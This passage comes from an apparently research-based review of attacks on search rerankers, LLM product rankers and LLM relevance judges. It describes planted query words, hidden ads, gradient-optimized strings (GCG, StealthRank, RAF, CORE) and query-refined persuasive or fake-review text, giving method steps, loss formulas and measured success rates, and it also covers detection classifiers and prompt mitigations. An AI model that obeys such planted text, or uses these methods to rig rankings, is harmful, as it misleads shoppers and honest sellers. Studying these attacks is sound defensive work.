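A gain of 64 places is also modest in a list of 1,000, and documents near the top moved least. When the team planted the most effective text in every irrelevant candidate, monoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 data fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, a far smaller loss than planted instructions caused in most LLM rankers.

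Parry and colleagues also had language models rewrite passages to include the template words, or add a one-sentence summary containing them. Both methods raised passages only two or three places under monoT5-base on the 2019 data. But the summaries also raised passages two to four places under BM25, because they repeated useful terms from the passage. Passages with summaries would therefore be more likely to be retrieved for reranking.

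### Hiding an advertisement in a relevant page

A publisher whose page already ranks well may want to add something else to it, such as an advertisement, while losing as few places in the ranking as possible.

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, added one promotional sentence to each of the top 100 passages for 43 queries. Some were stock sentences from Wikipedia edits rejected as promotional. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 wrote others to fit the passage. For instance, a passage on the symptoms of high blood pressure was given a sentence recommending a brand of vodka as a way to relax.

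monoT5 ranked a passage 12.9 places lower when a stock sentence was added at the start, but only 4.6 places lower when it was added at the end. A sentence written to fit the passage lowered it by about 9 places at the start and fewer than 2 at the end. BM25 ignores word order, so the sentence's position made no difference. It ranked passages 17 places lower with a stock sentence and 10 to 12 places lower with a fitted one.

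Parry and colleagues attribute this to "attention bleed-through", in which the model's favourable reading of relevant text carries over to whatever follows. Their other results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model gives more weight to the opening of a document. Text that human assessors had judged relevant raised a passage by 18 places when added at the start and 16 when added at the end, while irrelevant text lowered it by 9 at the start and 2 at the end.

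A closer test put irrelevant text directly before or after the sentence most similar to the query. The passage dropped 7 places when the text came before that sentence and 3 when it came after, as expected from bleed-through. But passages in this collection average fewer than four sentences, so moving the text past one sentence also moves it much closer to the end of the passage, which could also explain the difference.

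As a countermeasure, the team trained a classifier on examples of propaganda and combined its output with the relevance score. When run on short windows of each passage, the classifier detected 96% of the stock sentences but fewer than half of the fitted ones.

### Query words in unrelated passages

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tried to get arbitrary content to the top of the results. They inserted the query or just its keywords into a random passage, or a random sentence into a relevant passage. The table shows how four pointwise rerankers ranked the edited passage against the top 100 BM25 results for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. Each cell gives the percentage of trials in which the edited passage ranked first, then the percentage in which it ranked in the top five.

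| Reranker | Query once, at start of random passage | Query three times, at start | Random sentence at start of relevant passage | Random sentence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13 / 37 | 25 / 51 | 0 / 63 | 7 / 93 |
| monoT5-base | 8 / 27 | 29 / 61 | 0 / 57 | 17 / 97 |
| monoT5-large | 5 / 26 | 27 / 57 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 88 |
| RankT5-base | 2 / 9 | 16 / 43 | 7 / 74 | 14 / 97 |

The left half of the table measures promotion, since a random passage does not belong in the top five. The right half starts from the passage that the model already ranked first, so 97% in the top five only means that the extra sentence usually did not lower its rank much. The first-place rate is more informative there, because the edited passage had to outscore the unedited original. monoT5-base scored the version with a random sentence at the end higher than the original in 17% of trials.

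A seller's product is usually more relevant to the query than a random passage is. When Tamber and Lin added the query to the start of the passage that monoT5-large ranked fifth, the passage moved to first place 71% of the time. The loud electric grinder would therefore gain more from this trick than the brush would.

The risk also varies widely between collections. When the query was planted once in a random passage, monoT5-large ranked that passage first 4% of the time on the TREC 2019 data, 85% on SciFact and 99% on Climate-FEVER. Tamber and Lin point out that queries in SciFact and Climate-FEVER are claims, so a passage that repeats one may look like evidence for it. They don't include FiQA, a finance collection where the rate was 75%, in this explanation.

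A passage must also be retrieved before the reranker can score it. When competing against the whole collection, a random passage with the query planted once ranked in the top five less than 5% of the time for four dense retrievers and 18% of the time for a fifth. Repeating the query three times raised these rates to between 34% and 47%, so repetition helps with retrieval as well as reranking.

Replacing the random sentence with a hateful one generally did not protect the rerankers. With RankT5, the share of passages in the top five rose from 81% to 90%. These models were trained to score relevance, and a hateful sentence does not necessarily make the rest of the passage less relevant.

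### Language models as relevance judges

Some developers use language models to grade search results in place of human assessors, to evaluate a search system or to label training data for one. These relevance judges also read one passage at a time. Text that misleads them could make a bad ranker score well or add wrong labels to a new ranker's training data.

Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B score passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Planting the query or its keywords in an unrelated passage almost never earned a 3 from either model. Tamber and Lin note that Alaofi and colleagues sometimes fooled GPT-4 this way in 2024.

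Relevant passages with an unrelated sentence did much better. With the sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave a 3 in 53% of trials and at least a 2 in 98%. The 98% figure overstates the failure, because the judge's prompt says a 2 can apply when the answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information", which describes these passages well. A 3 is harder to defend, since it requires the passage to be dedicated to the query.

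GPT-4o was also less strict about a sentence at the start than at the end, where it gave a score of 3 in 31% of trials. Rerankers show the reverse pattern. When the sentences were of similar length, hateful text received a 3 in 41% of trials and random text in 63%.

The attacker can generate a passage instead of finding a good one to copy. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write passages of about 100 words that answered each query and then put a random sentence at the start. The GPT-4o judge gave 99% of them a 3, though it may have favoured text that the same model wrote. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 3 to fewer than 1%. The rerankers placed these passages first in 25% to 54% of trials.

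As mitigations, Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 for irrelevant harmful content and never to give a 3 to a passage with unrelated material. On the 2019 data, the share of passages containing a random sentence that got a 3 fell from 43% to 10%, averaged over the different placements and amounts of text. But the average difference between GPT-4o's grades and those of human assessors rose from 0.56 to 0.64, so the mitigations also made its grades for ordinary passages less accurate.

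They also trained classifiers to filter out edited passages. A classifier trained on random sentences missed about 1% of random-sentence edits on the TREC 2019 data but 9% on biomedical text. Another, trained on hateful sentences, missed 26% of the random-sentence edits on the 2019 data. The first classifier also flagged 1.2% of ordinary passages, which would wrongly remove roughly 100,000 from a collection of 8.8 million.

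### A model trained to write the planted text

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained language models to write a sentence that raises a given passage for a given query. Their method, CRAFT, has three steps:

1. A language model reads the query, the target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences. The team inserts them at different points, has MiniLM rerank the results, and feeds the best attempts back for up to five rounds. A sentence may not contain or answer the query, but it must include at least five related key terms.
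2. The team fine-tunes a second model on the sentences that worked best.
3. That model writes several sentences for each passage. Further training makes it more likely to produce the ones that reached the top ten than the ones that narrowly failed.

The next table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten on unseen queries, using the stronger of two trained models. MiniLM's ranking determined the starting groups.

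| Target ranker | Type | From places 51–100 | From places 996–1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder, used in training | 45 | 22 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 43 | 24 |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 43 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Embedding model | 28 | 5 |
| RankZephyr | Listwise LLM ranker | 19 | 6 |

The attack worked almost as well on the other cross-encoders. All three had trained on the same collection, MS MARCO, which may have given them similar weaknesses. The attack worked less often on the other two types, but still often enough to matter. Some transfer is unsurprising, because any relevance model has to use terms related to the query. Against MiniLM, training helped mainly with the passages at the bottom. For passages that started in places 51–100, an older method, EMPRA, did almost as well, at 44%.

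Bigdeli and colleagues present CRAFT as needing no access to the ranker after training, but their procedure for using the trained model inserts several candidate sentences, has the ranker score each version and keeps the best. The attack as described is therefore still a black-box attack. An attacker who had to choose one sentence without seeing any ranking would probably do worse.

### Why monoT5 and Flan-T5 seem to disagree

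monoT5 moved documents by dozens of places because of a repeated word, while Flan-T5, from the same family, barely reacted to planted instructions. Their training differs. monoT5 learned to produce one of two words after a fixed template, so text that resembles the template may shift its score without commanding anything. Flan-T5 learned to follow many kinds of written instructions, and the text planted in its tests was a command.

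The success rates also measure different things. For monoT5, any rise among 1,000 candidates counted as a success, while in the Flan-T5 tests the passage had to rank first in a group of two or four. Planting text in every irrelevant candidate barely changed either model's nDCG@10, so the models look much more alike on that measure, although the candidate lists differed in length.

The only explanation Parry and colleagues tested for monoT5's behaviour was that it avoids contradicting a planted answer, and their results went against it. They did not plant template words in documents for Flan-T5 or commands in documents for monoT5, so their results don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the text. The results do weaken the suggestion that Flan-T5's encoder protects it by reading a passage in both directions. Because monoT5 has the same kind of encoder, any such protection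 would have to be specific to commands.

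## Experiments with strings optimized by gradient

An attacker who has a ranker's weights can use its gradients to search for a planted string instead of writing one. Researchers have done this mostly with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and lists of eight to ten products. They report large gains, but a rerun of one method on the same products and models found almost none.

### One loss to minimize

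The four methods below share an objective. The attacker chooses the reply they want, usually one that opens with "1." and the product's name, and looks for a string that makes the model more likely to write it:

loss(string) = −log p(desired opening | prompt with the string in the target's description)

The loss is 3.91 (using natural logarithms) if the model would open its reply with the grinder-cleaning brush 2% of the time, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.11 at 90%. It depends only on the opening, because a numbered list that starts with the brush ranks it first. A string that lifted the brush from ninth place to second could leave the loss almost unchanged, even though second place would be enough for most sellers.

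The prompt in this formula also includes the customer's query and every competitor's description, so the attacker has to know or guess those as well as the developer's instruction.

Trying every possible change would take too long. A string of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama-2's, allow 960,000 single-token swaps, and measuring the effect of each one means running the model again. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to defeat chatbots' safety training, narrows these down. The settings here come from *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which used GCG as a baseline:

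1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the string. This gives a rough estimate of how much any replacement token would raise or lower the loss.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 30 positions, which leaves 7,680 swaps.
3. Pick 20 of these at random, try each in the prompt and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss and repeat.

Suppose the brush's string starts at a loss of 3.91 and the search samples only four swaps. The numbers are invented.

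| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Measured loss | Probability that the brush comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2, token A | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0% |
| Position 5, token B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 6.1% |
| Position 5, token C | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Position 9, token D | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7% |

The search keeps token B, which triples the brush's chance of coming first. The gradient favoured token A, but a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The search therefore measures the loss before making a swap. The procedure doesn't optimize for meaning or grammar, so the string usually ends up as gibberish.

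### Coffee machines and the order of the list

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used GCG to promote products in a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines. They call the optimized string a strategic text sequence. The ranker was Llama-2, an open model, and the query asked for an affordable machine. The string began as a row of asterisks in the target product's information, and the search ran for 2,000 iterations.

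One target, ColdBrew Master, cost $199, and Llama-2 almost never recommended it. After 100 iterations of optimization, it was the top recommendation. In one sample reply, the model described it as relatively inexpensive and ranked it above machines costing $59 or less. The other target, QuickBrew Express, cost $89 and usually came second. Its rank fell for a few iterations, then rose to first and stayed there. In 200 further runs with each string, each product came first far more often than without its string.

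Those runs kept the ten products in the same order as during the search. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the string improved ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. QuickBrew Express moved down about as often as it moved up, so its string had no overall benefit.

A search with a fixed order minimizes the loss for one exact prompt, and the string it finds may work only next to particular neighbours or at a particular place in the list. A real seller can't control either. The remedy is to shuffle the products at every iteration, so that a string has to keep working across many orders to survive:

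average loss = mean over product orders of −log p(desired opening | prompt in that order)

With this change, both strings helped much more often on shuffled lists and rarely did harm. Kumar and Lakkaraju show the size of the improvement only in charts.

The experiment showed that the attack can work, but it provides little evidence of how often it would. The 200 runs repeat the model's random choice of words for the same strings, so they don't test more products or strings. Only the order of the products changed between the search and the test; the query, the nine competitors and the researchers' own prompt stayed the same. Kumar and Lakkaraju assume that the target has already been retrieved, which makes this a frozen context. They suggest the strings might work on closed models, as GCG strings for other purposes have, but they didn't test this.

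### Adding fluency to the objective

A shop could catch gibberish with a filter that rejects high-perplexity text (later tests of defences examine how well this works). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens each time. Tang and colleagues measured perplexities from about 2,400 to 143,000 for GCG strings on the Kumar and Lakkaraju product data.

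Their own method, StealthRank, tries to keep the text readable by minimizing an "energy" with three terms:

energy = 50 × rank term + 1 × fluency term + 5 × word term

The rank term is the loss defined above. The fluency term is low when the language model gives each token a high probability based on the tokens before it. The word term is meant to penalize words such as "recommend" and "top", which a filter might look for. The paper's formula has a minus sign that would reward those words instead, but the results suggest the sign is a misprint.

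StealthRank doesn't swap whole tokens. For each position it stores a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts them slightly at each step. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics:

new scores = old scores − 0.03 × gradient of the energy + random noise

The noise helps the search escape poor solutions early on, and it shrinks over the 2,000 steps. At the end, the method takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Tang and colleagues get the starting text by asking the model itself to write something that would put the product at the top of the list.

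The StealthRank experiments used four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Vicuna-7B). On lists of ten products (books, cameras and coffee machines), the target's average rank was between 1.5 and 2.5 with StealthRank and between 3.5 and 5.8 with GCG strings. On lists of eight products taken from retail pages, the ranges were 1.9 to 2.4 and 3.6 to 5.2. StealthRank's text had a perplexity of 51 to 110 on the ten-product lists, far lower than that of the GCG strings, but the samples in the paper are still visibly broken English.

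The comparison was closer with Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which another language model writes the text and revises it after seeing how the ranker responds, without using gradients. On the ten-product lists, the method tied with StealthRank on DeepSeek-7B and did slightly better on Vicuna-7B, and its text was more fluent. But at least 60% of its final texts contained the listed promotional words, compared with 10% to 43% for StealthRank. Tang and colleagues note that models this small often failed to follow the method's long prompts, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

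They then changed the weights of the three terms, using coffee machines and Llama-3.1-8B. With only the rank term, 62% of the successful texts contained promotional words, compared with 6% for the full method. Optimizing for rank alone thus often produces text that resembles an ordinary planted instruction. This may be partly because the starting text was written in response to a request for that kind of wording. The effect on rank is less clear. The four versions had average ranks between 1.1 and 1.8, but the full method averaged 1.2 in this test and 1.8 for the same model and products elsewhere in the paper.

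The strings were also fragile. Replacing one token in one example, and two in another, took the product from first place to not being mentioned at all. These replacements occurred during the search, so stopping it slightly earlier or later could determine whether the attack worked.

### Choosing readable tokens one by one

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, avoid the final conversion from scores to tokens. Their method, Rank Anything First (RAF), writes the planted text from left to right and settles each token before moving on to the next. It chooses a token in two stages:

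1. It uses the gradient of the rank loss, together with how probable each token is as a continuation of the description, to shortlist 512 candidates.
2. It measures both losses for every candidate and combines them as 40 × rank loss + *w* × readability loss. It then picks one at random, with lower totals more likely to win.

The two stages repeat until the best candidate stops changing. The readability loss is −log of the token's probability given the text so far. Its weight depends on how certain the model is about the next token:

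*w* = 2 × (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty, and its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for Llama-3.1. Midway through a stock phrase, the entropy might be 2, which gives a *w* of 1.66, so an odd word would incur a large penalty. At the start of a new clause, it might be 8, which gives a *w* of 0.64 and leaves the search freer to pick a token that raises the rank.

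Xing and colleagues used the same four models and ten-product lists, with strings of 30 tokens and ten random seeds. RAF's average rank for each combination of model and product type was between 2.4 and 5.3. Perplexity was between 11 and 29, measured over the original description and the planted text together. Tang and colleagues measured the planted text alone, so the two sets of perplexities can't be compared. When Xing and colleagues measured StealthRank over the combined text, its perplexity was between 40 and 96.

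On Llama-3.1-8B, RAF's readability loss improved both rank and fluency. The full method had an average rank of 3.7 and a perplexity of 14. Without the readability loss, the rank worsened to 5.0 and perplexity rose to 75. Xing and colleagues attribute this to an unstable shortlist of tokens, which made it hard for the search to converge on one. With the readability loss alone, the average rank was 5.8, so longer and more fluent descriptions did not help by themselves.

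One of RAF's texts, for a fictitious adventure novel, states that the book won a Pulitzer Prize. Such a prize would be a good reason to rank the book higher, so the text works as a false claim about the product and doesn't rely on a quirk of the model's weights. Other texts used the same stock phrases about materials and ease of use for different products, and Xing and colleagues point out that a shop could find these by looking for duplicates across its listings. RAF also sometimes produced a natural continuation of the product description that had no effect on the rank.

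### Two sets of results for the same methods

Xing and colleagues also reran StealthRank and GCG and got very different results. The table shows the target's average rank across books, cameras and coffee machines, where 1 is best.

| Model | StealthRank, Tang and colleagues | StealthRank, Xing and colleagues | GCG, Tang and colleagues | GCG, Xing and colleagues | RAF, Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
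| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

If each of ten products takes a turn as the target, the average rank without planted text should be 5.5. By that standard, StealthRank improved the target's rank only on Vicuna-7B, and GCG did not on any model. But neither paper reports a measured baseline, and 5.5 is correct only if the model lists all ten products. If it listed five and the rest counted as eleventh, the average would be 7. The closest thing to a control is RAF's readability-only version, which averaged 5.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, about two places worse than the full RAF.

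Xing and colleagues shuffled the list and say that earlier tests always put the target last. But Tang and colleagues describe putting the target last only during the search and shuffling the list for the final test, so the target's position doesn't obviously explain the gap. The choice of string might explain it. Tang and colleagues kept whichever text in a small batch ranked best. Xing and colleagues found that StealthRank often produces its best texts early and worse ones later, because the scores keep improving while the tokens they convert to do not. In one example, the product ranked seventh at the start, first after 299 steps and ninth after 999.

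Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, since both papers have the same last author, Xiyang Hu. Scoring may also contribute, since Nimase and colleagues later rescored such strings under a common protocol and found that the evaluation script alone can change a method's measured gain five-fold. StealthRank's average rank of 1.5 is therefore a result under one team's procedure, and the only evidence so far for RAF's advantage is a test by the team that designed it.

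### Strings made on one model and used on another

When a shop or answer engine uses a closed model, an attacker can't get the weights and has to optimize a string on an open model and hope that it transfers. Xing and colleagues tested transfer between open models with the camera lists. Strings that RAF optimized on Llama-3.1-8B gave an average rank of 3.4 on that model and between 3.3 and 3.9 on the other three. On Vicuna-7B, they did better than strings optimized on Vicuna-7B itself (3.3 against 4.0). This would make sense if much of the effect came from what the text claims about the camera.

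On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model, the average rank was 5.8 with RAF and 6.0 with StealthRank, both slightly worse than the expected 5.5. Xing and colleagues describe attacks on closed rankers as an open problem and don't claim that RAF manipulates these models reliably.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report much more success. The string variant of their method, CORE, uses Llama-3.1-8B as a shadow model, a stand-in for the closed model. They put a few examples of the closed model's queries and ranked replies into the shadow model's prompt so that it imitates them. They then minimize the usual loss, −log p(a list with the target in the top places), for 2,000 iterations. The search adjusts the embeddings of a 20-character string, which starts as a row of exclamation marks, and converts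 the result back into text.

The data came from Amazon searches for 200 products in each of 15 categories. Each search supplied ten candidates, and the target was always the last of them. For home and kitchen products, these were the results in percent:

| Closed model | Target in first place | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 54 |
| Claude 4 | 34 | 58 |
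| Grok-3 | 31 | 52 |

Jin and colleagues compare these results with a baseline of 0% for every model and category. They say the models mostly follow the order in which they receive the products, so the last one has almost no chance. But it is surprising that the target never reached the top five in any category, and the paper also calls the baseline "the original ranking". If that means Amazon's order, the target scores zero by definition, and nobody measured how often the models would have promoted it without the string. They also did not test an arbitrary string of the same length. The gain could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, and it applies only to products that start in last place.

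The imitation step showed no clear benefit either. Jin and colleagues transferred strings from the older methods, also made on Llama-3.1-8B, to the same closed models. On GPT-4o, GCG strings put the target first 32.5% of the time, almost the same rate as CORE's string, while StealthRank reached 42% and RAF 44%. CORE's rate fell to 28% with Vicuna-13B as the shadow model and 24% with Mistral-7B.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.1 test. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, RAF put the target first 44% of the time, in the top three 61% of the time and in the top five 78% of the time. Even if every target outside the top five finished tenth, the average rank would be about 4 or better. The disagreement could be due to the newer model, the different products or Xing and colleagues' shuffling of their lists. Nobody has run both models under the same conditions.

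CORE's string would also be easy to spot. Its perplexity, measured with the small language model GPT-2, was about 1,500, compared with about 30 for the original descriptions. Twenty human annotators judged 98.5% of the samples with the string and 12% of the unedited ones to be manipulated. The paper's headline 80% success rate at putting a product first comes from CORE's two other variants, which refine readable text by querying the ranker. When Jin and colleagues planted the string in one of the top three products and the readable texts in the other two, the product with the string ranked last of the three in about 66% to 76% of trials.

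## Experiments with persuasive text refined by querying the ranker

An attacker without access to a ranker's weights can still have a second language model write a passage for a product's description. The attacker then asks the ranker for recommendations and has the model revise the passage based on the results. In laboratory tests, this moved products from the bottom of short lists to or near the top. Some of the passages still contain commands to the ranker, but others read like ordinary buying advice or a customer review.

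### A search through a tree of drafts

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the query-based method that Tang and colleagues compared with StealthRank. Mehrotra and colleagues published the method in 2023 as a way to get chatbots to produce harmful content. The original version needed another language model to judge each reply, because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The adapted version scores a product by its place in the list, which is easy to count. In a list of eight, the first product mentioned scores 8, the second 7 and so on, and a product left out of the reply scores 0.

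The search has four steps:

1. The writing model proposes nine texts for the target's page, three from each of three starting points.
2. The team puts each text at the start of the page and asks the ranker for recommendations twice, with the eight pages in random order. The text's score is the average over the two replies.
3. The team keeps the five texts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
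4. For each of the five, the writing model looks back over the earlier attempts on that branch, the ranker's replies and the scores. It notes what to change and writes three new versions, which go back to step 2.

In an example with invented numbers, the loud electric grinder usually ranks seventh of eight, for a score of 2. With a draft that praises its motor, it ranks sixth in one reply and seventh in the other, averaging 2.5. With another draft, which argues that a strong motor finishes sooner and so the noise is brief, it ranks fourth and fifth, averaging 4.5. If both drafts survive, each gets three revisions. The search ends when a revision of the second draft brings the grinder to first in one reply and second in the other, averaging 7.5.

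The search stops when a text averages more than 7 or after five rounds, so it tries at most 69 texts and uses at most 138 replies. Pfrommer and colleagues paid model providers about $515 for all their experiments, which included 200 of these searches. They kept the search small to save money, and they note that a company promoting a single product could afford a much larger one.

### Results on fifty kinds of product

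Pfrommer and colleagues collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers' websites for their dataset, RAGDOLL. The experiments used 50 categories, from shampoo to lawn mowers, with eight brands in each and one page per brand. Each page was cut to 1,000 characters. They prompted the ranker to recommend all eight products, with the best first. In each category, they tried to promote the product with the lowest average score.

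| Ranker | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.1 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |

The last column divides the gain by the difference between the starting score and the maximum of 8. A product that rose from a score of 2 (seventh place) to 7 (second place) would have made 5/6 of the possible gain, or 83%. GPT-4 Turbo was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model.

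Pfrommer and colleagues did not compare the finished texts with the writing model's first drafts or with a fixed instruction. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the search and how much would have come from any planted text.

### Brand name, page and position

A seller can rewrite a page but can't easily change what a model already associates with a brand. To find out how much the page text and the brand each matter, Pfrommer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite every page in a category for each of the other brands, changing only the names. They then asked the rankers to order lists of products with these mismatched brands and pages.

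They measured the influence of each factor with an F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups of scores by the variation within them. Here are some invented scores for two brands and two pages:

| | Page X | Page Y |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 6, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Brand B | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |

Grouped by brand, the scores average 6.5 and 3.5, and F is 10.8. Grouped by page, they average 5.5 and 4.5, and F is about 0.5. An F of around 1 or below means the factor has no visible influence, so this ranker would be scoring by brand name.

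The brand and model name strongly affected GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, while the page had little effect in most categories. A Samsung tablet ranked high with almost any page. The exception was the page from CHUWI, a lesser-known brand, and that page ranked poorly under nearly every name. Names also strongly affected Llama 3 70B's rankings, but pages had more effect than they did on GPT-4 Turbo's. All the models ranked products higher when they came early in the prompt. This effect was strongest for Mixtral, with a median F of about 127 for position.

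Ordinary pages had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, so its 83% result is surprising. The planted texts must have contained something that manufacturers' pages lack, most likely a command. Pfrommer and colleagues suggested to the writing model that it command the ranker directly, and all three texts they print combine praise with a demand to list the product first. One also dictates the opening sentence of the ranker's reply. They suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. But they never tested the praise by itself, so their results can't show how far persuasion works without a command.

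### CORE's loop and its two styles

CORE, the method by Jin and colleagues whose optimized strings did poorly against readable text, provides a better test. Its other two variants contain no instruction to the ranker. They come from a loop that revises one draft at a time:

1. A language model called the generator reads the customer's query and the details of all ten candidates, and drafts a case for the target.
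2. The attacker appends the draft to the target's description and asks the ranker for a list.
3. A second model, the optimizer, compares this list with the one the attacker wants. If their similarity is below 0.7, it makes small improvements to the draft, and the attacker tries again.

The loop ends when the similarity reaches 0.7 or the attacker runs out of attempts. Because the threshold applies to the whole list, the loop can stop before the target reaches first place. If the measure were Spearman's rank correlation, for example, a list of ten with the target fourth instead of first and the other items in the desired order would score 0.93.

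In the reasoning style, the draft imitates a careful buyer thinking through the options. Jin and colleagues' example for an air fryer explains the types on sale, lists the features that matter, compares several brands and concludes that the target is the best. In the review style, the generator writes as a customer who has bought the product and makes a similar case. The example's reviewer claims to have used the product for six months and tried at least five brands, and calls a competitor overrated. Both texts urge the shopper to buy, but neither addresses the ranker.

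### Results on ProductBench

Jin and colleagues tested both styles on ProductBench, the same set of Amazon searches they used to test their strings. It has 200 products in each of 15 categories, and each listing includes the name, price, rating, number of reviews and descriptions. The target was again the last of ten products. The table shows how often, in percent, it reached first place and the top five in the home and kitchen category.

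| Ranker | Reasoning, first | Reasoning, top five | Review, first | Review, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 92 | 79 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 88.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 |
| Claude 4 | 83.5 | 95 | 82 | 93.5 |
| Grok-3 | 77 | 88 | 78.5 | 90.5 |

Jin and colleagues report headline rates of 80.3% for first place, 86.6% for the top three and 91.4% for the top five, which they describe as averages over all 15 categories using the best style. But all three figures exactly match the averages over both styles and all four models in the home and kitchen category, so they may describe only that category. This makes little difference to the size of the claim, because most of the other categories have similar or slightly higher rates.

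Jin and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 4 respond more to reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 to reviews. The table fits this, but with 200 targets, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. For groceries, office products, computers, luggage and industrial supplies, the review also did better than reasoning on GPT-4o and Claude 4. With Claude 4, the review put the target in the top five in at least 98.5% of trials in each of these categories. The clearest difference between the models is that Grok-3 was usually a little harder to manipulate.

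By default, the same model served as generator, optimizer and ranker. Using a different company's model as the generator or the optimizer lowered the first-place rate in the home and kitchen category by at most nine points, and occasionally raised it. An attacker therefore doesn't need to use the ranker to write the text, but still has to query the ranker to refine it.

CORE also did far better than the tree search in Jin and colleagues' comparison, where the tree search put home and kitchen products first on GPT-4o only 34% of the time. But the small open model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tree search's texts, which were then transferred to GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself wrote CORE's texts, with feedback from the ranker they were meant to sway. The comparison mostly shows the value of a strong writing model and direct feedback, and is weak evidence on whether a loop is better than a tree search.

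### What the success rates depend on

Both studies use a frozen context, so the target is always in the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues checked whether their edits changed what a page is about. Using embeddings of whole pages, they found a median similarity of 0.93 between edited pages and their originals, compared with 0.47 between unrelated pages. This suggests that the edits mostly preserved the topic, but not that a retriever would still find the page, because a retriever compares it with the query and with competing pages. When Yin and colleagues added a real retriever, it still found between 87% and 98.5% of products edited with the tree search or CORE's two readable styles.

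CORE's baseline of 0% is as doubtful here as it was for the strings. Jin and colleagues attribute it to position bias, which they express in a formula:

log P(product at place *k* comes first) = quality of its text − λ*k* + constant

Here λ is the penalty for each place further down. The paper's example, with λ = 0.3 and *k* = 10, puts the chance of first place at no more than about 5%, which the paper treats as close to zero. In a category of 200 products, however, 5% would mean ten first places for each model, and the reported baseline has none. To match that baseline, the models would have to follow Amazon's order much more closely than the example assumes.

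The test of the optimized string against the two readable texts suggests that the models don't always follow the order they receive. Jin and colleagues varied which of the top three products carried which text. The reasoning text won 62% to 65% of trials when it came first and the review second, and the review won 72.5% to 75% when the two were swapped, so order mattered between two strong texts. But when the string came first, the reasoning text second and the review third, the review won 58% to 62% of trials, whereas a model that copied the order would have put the string first every time.

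A ranker that ordered the ten products at random would put the target first 10% of the time and in the top five 50% of the time. Compared with that baseline, an 80% first-place rate would still be a large effect, but the 91% top-five rate would look less dramatic. The readable texts also lack a control of the same length. The air fryer examples run to several paragraphs, and the extra detail alone might raise a product's rank.

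### Why it works without a command

A ranker has only text as evidence, so it can't test a description's claim that a grinder is quieter than its rivals. If the description gives plausible reasons, ranking the grinder higher is a sensible response to the evidence in the prompt, even if the claim is false. CORE's generator can also criticize particular competitors, because its input includes all ten listings.

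Jin and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning strongly shapes a model's decisions. Text written as step-by-step reasoning may steer the ranker towards a conclusion it would otherwise have to reach itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* partly supports this. It found that models infer a text's source partly from its style, so a ranker might process a planted rationale as its own reasoning.

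The review style did about as well as the reasoning style, but this doesn't settle whether imitating the model's reasoning is necessary, because the review in Jin and colleagues' example keeps the same sequence of headings as the reasoning text. A cleaner test would put the same claims into a plain product description. If that worked equally well, the effect would come mostly from the claims. The loop could also be finding wording that happens to suit one particular model. Testing the text on other models would reveal this if the text lost its effect.

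### How it differs from false advertising

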